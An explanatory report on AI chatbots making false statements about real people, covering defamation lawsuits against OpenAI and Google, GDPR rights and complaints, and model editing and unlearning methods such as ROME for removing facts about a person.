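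Cason first held that a reasonable person in Riehl's position would not have understood the output as stating "actual facts" about Walters. Riehl had received warnings from ChatGPT that it could not open the link and that its knowledge cutoff was September 2021, before the lawsuit began. OpenAI also warned of inaccurate output in its terms. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT produced fabricated information, had a copy of the real complaint, and found within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

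The second reason was that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He presented no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. According to ABA Journal, Walters' lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that invents statements about people. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, under which a company is liable for every error, however careful it was. She also found that Walters, whose radio programme reached 1.2 million people in each quarter of an hour, was a public figure, at least on gun rights. He therefore had to prove actual malice, but he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular output would probably be false.

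Third, Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him, which defeated any presumption of harm. He also could not get punitive damages, because Georgia law requires a claimant to request a correction first and he had not done so.

Other courts do not have to follow this ruling by one trial judge, and the facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI because the output's only known reader did not believe it. The court's first reason would be much less convincing if the reader were a landlord deciding whether to rent a flat to someone they had never heard of.

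Goldman, a law professor, is scathing about Walters' decision to sue but also sees problems in the court's reasoning. He argues that if general warnings are enough to defeat a claim, nobody could win a case of this kind, and that the court measured OpenAI's care against an industry standard that a company of its size largely sets. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) argues that the decision rewards developers for warning users and reducing errors, and encourages journalists to check what a chatbot tells them. These are real benefits, but the person named in the chatbot's output never agreed to the warning and cannot make readers check the output.

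The negligence finding may be the easiest to avoid in a later case, because it rested on a lack of evidence. A claimant could call an expert to compare a model with its competitors or its predecessor. In OpenAI's own test of questions about people, for example, o3 hallucinated at twice the rate of o1. Releasing a less reliable model is not necessarily negligent, but the comparison would give a court evidence to consider.

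### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements that he says its AI products generated between 14 August and 17 October that year. According to his complaint, they included claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, had been convicted of assault and had shot a man in the leg. He alleges that the sources cited for such claims were also invented. Google has not argued that the statements are true.

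In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) decided only whether the case could continue. On a motion to dismiss, a Delaware judge assumes the complaint's factual allegations are true and asks whether the claimant could possibly win. This test is easier for a claimant to meet than the federal one, which requires a plausible claim. Adams made no finding about what Google's products had produced, who had seen it or what Google knew. For the purposes of the motion, Google accepted that AI output can be defamatory, but argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. Adams rejected all three arguments on 24 July 2026.

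To show publication, Starbuck described two people who had asked him about false claims they had seen. He also cited an alleged statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to distrust everything its AI produced about him except this statement. Adams replied that the figure could be correct, and that at this stage she had to draw reasonable inferences in his favour.

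The number is very weak evidence. A chatbot does not normally have access to other people's conversations, and it can invent a statistic about itself as easily as it can invent a criminal conviction. The same applies to another "admission", that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against people its executives disagreed with. Adams called this theory sensational but declined to disregard it before discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Google's usage logs and engineering records would be far better evidence on both points.

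Starbuck's allegations about notice are stronger. He had complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024 about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, and exchanged emails with a Google employee. Google's legal department received letters from him on or around 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams had not seen the letters, but thought it possible that they identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for correcting them. The opinion treats Bard's statements only as possible evidence of what Google knew, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) presents them as the subject of the lawsuit.

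Google relied heavily on the Walters ruling and on its own warnings to users. Adams answered that the Georgia court had ruled after seeing the evidence, while she did not know which warnings had appeared beside which answers. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. She found that Starbuck's alleged emotional distress, including fear of an attack on his family, met even Tennessee's stricter rule on damages.

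Starbuck's success at this stage is a poor predictor of the outcome. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss in January 2024 but lost 16 months later, after the court considered the evidence.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene's lawsuit in federal court in Chicago concerns Google's AI Overviews, which many people see without choosing to use a chatbot. His complaint alleges that in May 2025 the summaries described him as serving a life sentence, at one point for murdering three women. One summary cited Wikipedia, but according to the complaint, the article contained no such claim.

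The television series *Black Bird* dramatises how Keene went into a prison to get a confession from a suspected serial killer. The summary may have given Keene the suspect's role, much as Copilot wrongly described a court reporter as a defendant.

Google argued that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact, because disclaimers accompany them, as Law360's *Google* (2026) reported in January. In September Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the case to proceed. According to Bot Mutiny, he treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact that he could not resolve on a motion to dismiss. Keene counts as a limited public figure, so he must prove actual malice.

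The amended complaint of 14 October adds statements from June to September 2026. One called Keene a "successful drug/gun dealer" and another a "former drug-dealing kingpin". In the complaint, Keene denies that he ever sold guns or was a kingpin. These claims could be harder to win than those about the invented murders, because a court may have to decide how much an exaggeration adds to the harm done by the true parts of someone's history. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October, and none of its allegations has been proved.

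### Why a complaint followed by repetition may matter

Courts generally assess fault as of the time of publication. If a newspaper learns of a mistake from a complaint made after it printed the article, the claimant cannot use that complaint to prove that the editor knew beforehand. A chatbot, however, produces a new answer each time someone asks. If a company learns on 1 August that its chatbot falsely calls someone a rapist, and the chatbot repeats the claim on 14 August, the claimant can argue that the company already knew when it published the second answer.

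Keene makes this argument too. He alleges that he complained to Google several times from late May 2025, and that the company apologised privately for an unknown error but let false claims continue for 17 months. In Walters' case, OpenAI had received no complaint before the only known output. The difference is important, but neither Adams nor Durkin has decided whether notice followed by repetition proves actual malice.

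A claimant would still have to connect the warning with the later statement. A company that receives a letter about an invented assault is not obviously on notice that its chatbot will invent a shooting. Whether the claimant can show a connection could depend on the technical cause of the false statements. If the model has learned a stable association between a name and sexual crime, the company can ask it the same question a few hundred times and see the accusation recur. But if the model has learned almost nothing about the person and invents something different each time, fixing one answer may not prevent the next.

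The people responsible for the output would also have to be the ones who knew. Google argued that letters to its legal department did not show what its engineers knew. Adams would not assume that the lawyers had no responsibility for the output, but Starbuck will eventually need evidence about particular people.

Companies may reply that they had no reliable way to correct the model. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no authority requiring him to. Microsoft's apparent block on Bernklau's name shows that a company can at least stop a chatbot from answering questions about someone.

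Starbuck's earlier case against Meta also involved repeated complaints. He alleged that its chatbot had falsely linked him with the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol and with Holocaust denial. According to Quinn Emanuel, the case settled in August 2025, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias. His complaints may have strengthened his negotiating position, but a settlement sets no legal precedent.

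### A namesake and a company

Battle v. Microsoft could have produced a ruling on namesakes. A single Bing summary described the career of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and then, after the word "However", the prison sentence of Jeffrey Battle, who was convicted of conspiring to wage war against the United States. Chiang and Lee found the same error in generated biographies.

In October 2024 the court sent the dispute to arbitration, a private process that does not create precedent. As a result, no US court has used the case to decide how much care a company must take to distinguish two people with almost the same name.

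The clearest claim of financial loss comes from Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, which alleges that Google's AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices. The company says that customers cancelled contracts, and it claims between $110 million and $210 million in damages. Reason's *Large Libel Models* reports that Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed a deadline, so the case returned to state court. Cancelled contracts are much easier to prove in court than a private person's suspicion that a landlord has read something false about them.

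### The dispute over Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". This rule usually protects a search engine that links to a defamatory article. The law defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so an AI company's protection depends on whether it is partly responsible for what its model writes.

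The case against immunity is that models often generate accusations that nobody has made before. Nobody had accused Walters of embezzlement, for example, before ChatGPT generated the claim. No outside author wrote it, and OpenAI built and trained the system that produced it, so OpenAI seems at least partly responsible for creating it.

Supporters of immunity answer that the model works from text that other people wrote and responds to the user's request. Courts have protected services that apply neutral automatic tools to other people's content, and search engines also select and shorten text when they display results. A Google spokesperson made a related point in the company's public reply to Starbuck, saying that creative prompting can make a chatbot produce something misleading. Another argument is that companies might stop their products from answering questions about people at all if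 every false sentence could lead to a lawsuit.

The argument for immunity is strongest when a chatbot quotes a false statement from a web page, and weakest when the model invents an accusation or combines facts about two people. Many search-based answers fall in between, and it can be difficult to tell whether an error came from the model's training or from retrieval. For example, if an AI Overview rewrites a true article and describes the witness as the criminal, it uses someone else's information but adds the defamatory claim.

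No ruling discussed here settles the question. The Georgia court did not base its decision on Section 230, and Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's claim. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* describes a brief that TLPC, an outside group, filed in the Walters case in support of neither side. TLPC argued against all-or-nothing rules and asked the court to consider the purpose of defamation law and the facts of each case.

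Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) reports that in Bouck, an advertising case, a court let claims continue on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The decision points towards holding platforms responsible, but it was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, and other courts need not follow it.

### Germany and England

A German court has gone further than any of the US courts in holding a company responsible. In a decision reported in June 2026, the Munich Regional Court granted the publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond a temporary injunction against Google. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, users who searched for either company with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, received an AI Overview beginning "Yes, [company] is known for dubious business practices."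 The system had confused the publishers with other companies.

The court treated the overview as Google's own content because the overview made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources (Moody, 2026, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*). Google was therefore directly responsible and could not rely on the protection that search engines have when they only link to other people's pages. According to ASIS International, the publishers had first sent Google a formal demand, and Google had not corrected the claims.

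This same issue divides the two sides over Section 230, and here the answer clearly favours the claimants. The remedy also differs from the damages sought in the US cases. German courts can order a company to stop repeating a false statement without proof that the company was negligent or knew the statement was false, so what it "knew" matters much less.

A commentary from UTS (2026), an Australian university, stresses that the decision is preliminary. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported on 15 June that Google was contesting it. Both claimants were companies, but the court's reasoning about whose content the overview is would apply equally to a false claim about a person.

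The Hamburg Regional Court had issued a similar interim order in September 2025. It concerned a false statement by xAI's chatbot Grok about the funding of Campact, a German campaigning association, so the claimant was again an organisation.

English law might instead have rejected Walters' claim for lack of serious harm to his reputation. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, notes that the Defamation Act 2013 requires such harm, which is hard to show when the only reader disbelieves the statement. Because a chatbot's answers vary between users, a claimant may also struggle to prove how many people saw the accusation. English courts have not yet decided who counts as the publisher of a chatbot's statement. Tedone also expects warnings to carry less weight as people come to trust AI more, because the reasonable reader of 2023 may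 differ from that of a few years later.

### What defamation law misses

Defamation law applies much more readily to a model's false claim that someone committed a crime than to most of the effects researchers have measured. For example, a recruitment system might give an applicant a lower score because of their name. If the software rejects low scorers automatically and nobody sees the score, it probably has not been published in the legal sense. If a recruiter reads the score, it still looks more like an opinion than a statement of fact, and the applicant would struggle to prove it false.

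Some labels come closer to statements of fact. If a company circulated a database that marked a politician's conduct as a "conflict of interest", readers could reasonably infer that the politician had done something specific. A "negative" sentiment label would be harder to challenge, because it describes the tone of a sentence about the politician rather than their conduct.

A memory shortcut can harm someone without defaming them, because truth is a defence to defamation. For example, a model might lower a job applicant's score because of a real conviction it learned about in training, even if the conviction is old and irrelevant to the job. Even a false label may not be defamatory. If a model put a namesake of Sheryl Crow under "entertainment", the mistake would not damage the namesake's reputation.

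A list of recommended experts usually contains no statement about the people it omits, so those people have no false statement to sue over.

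## Rights and duties under data protection law

Data protection law can apply where defamation law does not, for example to a true but outdated fact or a score that nobody publishes. The EU's main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018 and also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It governs personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A chatbot's developer is usually the controller for the chatbot's answers, and an employer who uses a model to score applicants is a controller for the scores.

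Personal data does not have to be true. A false claim that someone has a criminal conviction is still information about that person. These provisions matter most for people whom a model names or scores:

| Article | Right or duty |
|---|---|
| 5 | The controller must keep data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay |
| 15 | A person can get a copy of their data and information about its use, including the logic of certain automated decisions |
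| 16 | A person can have inaccurate data corrected |
| 17 | A person can have data erased in some circumstances, with an exception for freedom of expression |
| 21 | A person can object to some uses of their data |
| 22 | A person has a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions |

A controller normally has one month to answer a request, or three if the request is complex. It also needs a legal basis for using personal data. AI developers often rely on "legitimate interests", which requires that people's rights do not outweigh the developer's reasons for using the data.

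Each country has an authority that investigates complaints and can impose fines. When a company operates in several countries, the authority where it has its main European office normally takes the lead. For OpenAI, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

### Whether a model's weights contain personal data

An answer about a named person contains personal data, but authorities disagree about whether the model's weights do. The data protection authority of Hamburg, Germany, argues in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that they do not.

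A tokenizer splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the authority argues in its paper that none of these fragments contains information about her. Training produces numerical relationships between the fragments, which in the authority's view reflect general patterns of language. The EU's highest court has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but these exist to point to a particular device or car, and the authority argues that nothing in the weights has this function.

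Researchers have extracted training data from models, but the Hamburg authority doubts that this changes the legal position. An output can match the training data by chance, and checking for a real match requires access to that data. Means of identification count under the law only if they are legal and do not take disproportionate effort, and the authority thinks extraction attacks may meet neither condition.

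The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) takes a different view. The Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even though the weights represent it mathematically. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in its training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it through a query, even unintentionally. Authorities should decide case by case, but the EDPB rules out anonymity for any model designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training.

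The two positions have different practical results. The EDPB directly addresses the last question in the table, while its answers to the others follow from its test for anonymity.

| Question | Hamburg authority | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rights of access, correction and erasure apply to the model itself? | No, only to its input and output | Yes, in principle, unless the model is anonymous |
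| Does the GDPR cover the mere storage of a model? | No | Yes, unless the model is anonymous |
| Can a company use a model that another company trained unlawfully? | Yes, because only the developer is responsible | It should first make an appropriate check of how the developer trained the model, unless the model is anonymous |

Studies of how models recall people support the EDPB's factual premise. Staufer tested a small model and found that it had stored facts about nearly all the lesser-known people in the test. Experiments by Ferrando and colleagues suggest that models use the whole name to retrieve facts about a person, so examining fragments of the name separately misses the retrieval. An ordinary question often brings out such facts, without any attack on the model.

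These findings leave the legal question open, because a court could still require a more direct link between particular weights and a particular person. The EU's highest court had not ruled on this when either document appeared. Not all German authorities share Hamburg's emphasis. The federal authority, BfDI (2025), warned that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

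### The complaints against OpenAI

The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints about false information from ChatGPT. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts. The Austrian authority passed the case to Ireland's DPC, which assigned it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The case log, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in late 2025.

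The second complaint, from March 2025, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as having killed two of his sons. In the complaint, noyb (2025) quotes an answer that also included the attempted murder of a third son and a 21-year prison sentence. Holmen does have three sons and comes from Trondheim, where ChatGPT set the story.

The complaint does not establish how ChatGPT got these details right. It may have learned something about the family in training, or it may have guessed, since Holmen's name is recognisably Norwegian and Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities.

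noyb argues that OpenAI broke the duty of accuracy in Article 5 and that a warning about possible mistakes does not excuse this. Holmen had complained to OpenAI himself but received a standard reply. The group asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about him. It also suggested a fine.

In its complaint, noyb argued that Norway could handle the case itself, because OpenAI's Irish office seemed to have no real control over the model. The Irish DPC had nevertheless become the lead authority by June 2025. In late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, noyb still listed the case as pending.

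### Why blocking an answer may not correct the data

By the time noyb filed Holmen's complaint, ChatGPT had started searching the web for information about people and no longer called him a murderer. Noyb argues that this may not be enough, because false data could remain inside the model and the GDPR also applies to data that a company uses internally.

A block prevents a particular answer or stops the chatbot from discussing a person. If the model has learned to associate the person's name with crime, the association could still affect answers to differently worded questions or the output of other products built on the same model. It could also lower the person's score in a ranking, and a filter on the chatbot's answers wouldn't prevent this because the model can rank people without writing the accusation.

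By contrast, Techdirt argues that a model has no record of a person to disclose or correct, because it generates a plausible answer each time. This could well be true in Holmen's case, if the model had learned almost nothing about him and made the story up. Its weights would then contain no false fact about him to erase, and the remedy would be to make the model less likely to guess. The argument is weaker where the model has a stable association between a name and an accusation.

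Under either explanation, people can still challenge the answer itself. Even the Hamburg authority accepts that a person can demand correction and, where applicable, erasure of the output if a chatbot describes them wrongly. The dispute over weights mainly affects whether the company must do more than correct or erase the output.

A company may also struggle to excuse a breach of the rules by saying that its model is hard to change. According to The Decoder, an EDPB taskforce on ChatGPT stated that companies cannot use technical impossibility as a justification. But the duty of accuracy requires every "reasonable" step, so a company could still argue that an expensive or unreliable change to the model is not reasonable.

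### The Italian fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from using Italians' data in ChatGPT in March 2023, after a security fault exposed the titles of some users' conversations. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign.

According to the judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), a court in Rome, the Garante had found that OpenAI failed to report the security fault to it, identify a legal basis for training before starting to use the data, give people enough information, check users' ages or carry out an earlier information campaign. None of these breaches was a false statement about a named person, so the case would probably have settled little about accuracy even if the fine had been upheld.

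The court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. The DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The court held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland. The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended, but the court found no legal basis for treating them differently from ongoing ones.

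*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, finds this unconvincing. It points out that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish office. If so, no authority could punish breaches dating from ChatGPT's launch. It suggests that the EU's highest court may need to decide.

The ruling does not clear OpenAI of the alleged breaches. As PPC Land notes, the court did not examine them, and in principle they are now a matter for the DPC.

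### Following one request

Suppose Petra Lindqvale, the invented councillor who resigned because of illness, finds that a chatbot attributes her resignation to missing funds. She first has to prove her identity and show the company what is wrong. Council records could show that no money was missing. She should also save the prompt, the answer, the date and the product's name, because the chatbot may answer differently next time.

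It is uncertain how much proof she needs. In a 2022 case about Google's search results, the EU's highest court held that people who want a link removed must show that a significant part of the information is obviously inaccurate. They need to provide only the evidence they could reasonably be expected to find, and they do not have to win a lawsuit against the publisher first. A company could apply the same standard to a chatbot's answer, but the ruling does not cover chatbots.

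The company then has to find the data. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a case in which someone asked OpenAI in June 2023 for all the personal data about them that it had used in training. OpenAI explained that, unlike a search engine, it had no index of people. It could search the training data for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of the person. It searched for the person's email address and found nothing.

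The same search would probably miss the news article that falsely reported missing funds, because the reporter had no reason to include Lindqvale's email address. A search for her name would find the article, but might also return texts about other people with the same name.

The person in the Irish case also objected to the use of their data for training. OpenAI agreed to filter their verified personal data out of future training and not to train on content from their account. These measures do not change models that OpenAI has already trained. As far as the record shows, nobody tested what ChatGPT would write about the person. For Lindqvale, such a test would be more useful than a search for her email address.

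OpenAI gave a fuller answer 16 months after the original request, and only after the DPC had contacted it. The person was still dissatisfied, so OpenAI sent a further explanation. The DPC treated the complaint as resolved when the person did not reply to its last message, so the case is weak evidence that OpenAI's answer satisfied the GDPR.

If Lindqvale proves her point, the company could respond in several ways:

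| Measure | What it could fix | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | The accusation in that chatbot | The association in the weights |
| Supply a correct source | Answers that use the source | Tasks that rely on the model's memory |
| Change the weights | The learned association | Older copies of the model |
| Filter future training data | Later models | The current model, and any text the filter misses |

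Correction could create a new problem for her, because an accurate answer would reveal to everyone who asks that she was ill, and the GDPR gives health information special protection. She might prefer the chatbot to give no reason for her resignation, which is closer to erasure than to correction.

Lindqvale is also a public figure, at least locally, which limits what she can have erased. Article 17 does not require a company to erase information when keeping it is necessary for freedom of expression and information. In its 2014 *Google Spain* ruling on search results, the EU's highest court held that a person's rights generally outweigh the public's interest in finding information by searching for their name, but that a role in public life can change this. Lindqvale probably could not make the company remove her voting record or an accurate report about her expenses. She would probably have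 a stronger case against a false claim that she took money, because the public has much less interest in having access to it.

Staufer reports that Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove links from the results of searches for a name, 84% of them from private individuals. The share Google approves depends heavily on the subject of the request. It ranges from 3.4% to 34.4% across categories such as political or professional life, and from 48.2% to 96.8% across more sensitive categories such as addresses and sexual orientation. A language model has no entry equivalent to the link that Google can remove from its index.

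These rights give people little protection against slanted descriptions. If a chatbot accurately reports that a mayor closed two libraries but barely mentions that the mayor also balanced the budget, the mayor has no false statement to correct.

### When an organisation uses a model to score people

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The preamble gives automated recruitment as an example. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

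In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a score about someone is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with that person. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and a bank that had refused someone a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court rejected this argument because it would leave the person without effective protection, as the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

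The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning could also apply to a recruitment company that uses a language model to score applicants. If an employer rejects everyone below a fixed score, the score effectively determines who gets an interview. The recruitment company could then be responsible under Article 22 even though the employer sends the rejection letters. But if a recruiter reads every application and often disagrees with the scores, Article 22 probably does not apply.

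Rankings can hide how much the system decides. A recruiter who carefully reads the top 20 of 400 applications has made a human judgement about those 20, but the system has rejected the other 380. An applicant whose name moved them from 18th to 25th would be among the 380.

Other uses may not have a significant enough effect. Losing a job opportunity could qualify, but it is less clear whether being left off a list of suggested conference speakers would. Someone the model never recalls has an even weaker case, because the GDPR gives no one a right to appear on a list.

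A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that people in this position have a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the system actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but it may be sufficient to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person can see.

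If a name may have influenced a ranking, the name-swap test could supply part of this explanation. An employer could run the test on the application and report the average score under the real name and under invented ones. No ruling requires this, but it would show the applicant whether another name would have changed the result. The model's own justification of its score would be much less reliable than this test.

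An employer could also unknowingly break the GDPR's strict limits on using data about criminal convictions, because a model may take into account a conviction from its training data that the application doesn't mention. The general duties of fairness and accuracy apply whether or not a human makes the final decision.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Its GDPR amendments would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards including an unconditional right to object. Whether information counts as personal data would also depend more on whether the particular organisation holding it can reasonably identify the person. This could help a company argue that the model weights it holds are not personal data, although the argument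 would be difficult to make for a chatbot that answers questions about people by name.

The proposal would also make it easier to use automated decisions for contracts. A company could treat such a decision as necessary even if a human could have made it.

The EU has moved faster on a separate part of the package, the changes to the AI Act, its law on AI systems. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council reached a political deal on those changes in May 2026. The deal did not amend the GDPR, and the proposed GDPR changes were still going through the legislative process at the time.

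### The United Kingdom, California and Brazil

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's main rights after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions. Organisations can make significant automated decisions in more circumstances if they tell people about them, offer human intervention and let people contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

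California law addresses whether model weights can contain personal information more directly than EU law does. A 2024 amendment to the state's privacy law says that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. However, the law excludes much publicly available information, including information from widely distributed media, so it would not cover many facts that models learn about people from the news. From January 2027, California will also require businesses that use technology to replace human decisions in areas such as hiring to notify the people affected and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

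Brazil's data protection law gives people the right to request a review of fully automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions about their professional profile or credit. Unlike the GDPR, it does not generally prohibit such decisions or require a human to review them, so another automated system could review an applicant's score. If a company withholds its criteria as a trade secret, Brazil's data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination.

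## Changing the model: editing and unlearning what it holds about a person

Article 17 of the GDPR can require a company to erase a person's data, but an engineer cannot look someone up in a model's weights and delete the entry. Engineers can try to get a similar result by changing the weights in one of two ways. Model editing replaces one stored fact with another, and unlearning trains the model further so that it loses chosen facts or the influence of chosen data. In tests on famous people, both have greatly reduced the number of facts a model outputs about a person, usually while also damaging its answers about other people. There is much less evidence on whether these methods change how a model labels, scores or ranks the person.

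### From a name to a list of facts

An unlearning method needs a list of the facts to remove, the ways people might phrase them, and the facts to keep, but a request only names a person. Staufer points out that these methods generally assume someone has already supplied the list. People usually cannot see what a model has learned about them, but Staufer's test for stored facts could help to build it. The test can also include other true facts before each test sentence to make clear which person the sentence is about. For example, a sentence about how many children the rapper 50 Cent has can follow sentences giving his citizenship, birthplace and occupation.

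Asking the model what it knows about a person takes fewer resources. *Confess What You Know* (2026) uses a prompt that gives a name and asks for everything the model remembers about it. The resulting list can omit facts or the wording needed to elicit them. In one of the paper's examples, about an invented author, two ways of building the list failed to remove a fact from the model. A third removed it, but the model then answered the question with a garbled, repetitive sentence.

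The facts to keep are also hard to define. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning famous people, gives the example of forgetting Stephen King. The model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. The survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) adds that forgetting a person should cover aliases and descriptions as well as the name, and should leave knowledge of similar people intact.

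Some complaints are not about a fact that could go on the list. When a version of Llama 3 wrote "I hate Kevin Roose", the problem was the tone, and engineers had no false date or event to correct.

### How ROME edits one fact

Suppose a model describes Jonas Harkelby, the invented court reporter, as a convicted fraudster. An engineer could try to correct this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It has four steps:

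1. Locate the layer. The researchers ran the model on a fact it knew, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They ran it again with random noise added to the name, which made the right answer less likely. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal representation to its original value. The more this helped, the more important that representation was.
2. Compute a key. The engineer puts Harkelby's name after 50 short random texts and averages the signal that the feed-forward component produces at the last token of the name. This average is the key, k*.
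3. Compute a new value. The engineer searches for an output, v*, that would make the model describe Harkelby's role in the trial as "reporter".
4. Change the weights so that the key produces the new value, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

In the first step, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring a single representation, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward components in the middle layers contributed most of this effect, so ROME edits one of them.

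The fourth step uses this formula:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*]

W is the table of weights that turns keys into values, and Ŵ is the table after the edit. The term v* − Wk* is the difference between the output the engineer wants and the current one. C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually vary and helps the edit avoid patterns that many other names share. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying a column by a row gives a rank-one matrix, a table in which every row is a multiple of the same row.

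Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two and leaves out C. The first number in each value stands for "reporter" and the second for "offender". The rows of W are (0, 1) and (2, 0), and Harkelby's key is (2, 1). The current output is (1, 4), which favours "offender", and the engineer wants (6, 0). The gap is (5, −4). Dividing it by k*ᵀk* = 2² + 1² = 5 gives Λ = (1, −0.8), so the edit adds (2, 1) to the first row of W and (−1.6, −0.8) to the second. The table shows the result for Harkelby and two other people.

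| Person | Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas Harkelby, reporter | (2, 1) | (1, 4) | (6, 0) |
| Someone with an unrelated name | (1, −2) | (−2, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| A convicted fraudster with a similar name | (2, 0) | (0, 4) | (4, 0.8) |

The edit corrects Harkelby's entry and leaves the unrelated person alone, but it also turns a real fraudster into a reporter. Another person with key k receives this share of the change:

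share = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*

For the fraudster in the table, the share is 4/5, or 80%. For a namesake it would be close to 100%, because the key comes from the name. Adding a description after the name, such as "Jonas Harkelby, the dentist", would not lower it, because the model has already formed the key. Meng and colleagues did not test namesakes, but these results follow from their formula.

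In the third step, ROME's search for the new value also favors values that leave the model's predictions for "Jonas Harkelby is a" mostly unchanged. This normally stops an edit to one property from changing everything else the model associates with the person. It could work against the correction of a false accusation, because "convicted fraudster" may be the prediction that needs to change.

In a test of 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This is good evidence that the method changes the answer to the question the engineer chose, but weaker evidence for the theory behind the method. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) questions whether locating a fact in a particular layer helps engineers decide where to edit.

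### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit add

MEMIT extends ROME to thousands of facts and spreads each change over several layers. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) uses MEMIT's rule for dividing the change. If the full change is δ and the last layer to edit is L, layer ℓ receives δ / (L − ℓ + 1). With five layers to edit, the target for the first is a fifth of the change, and the last makes up whatever is still missing.

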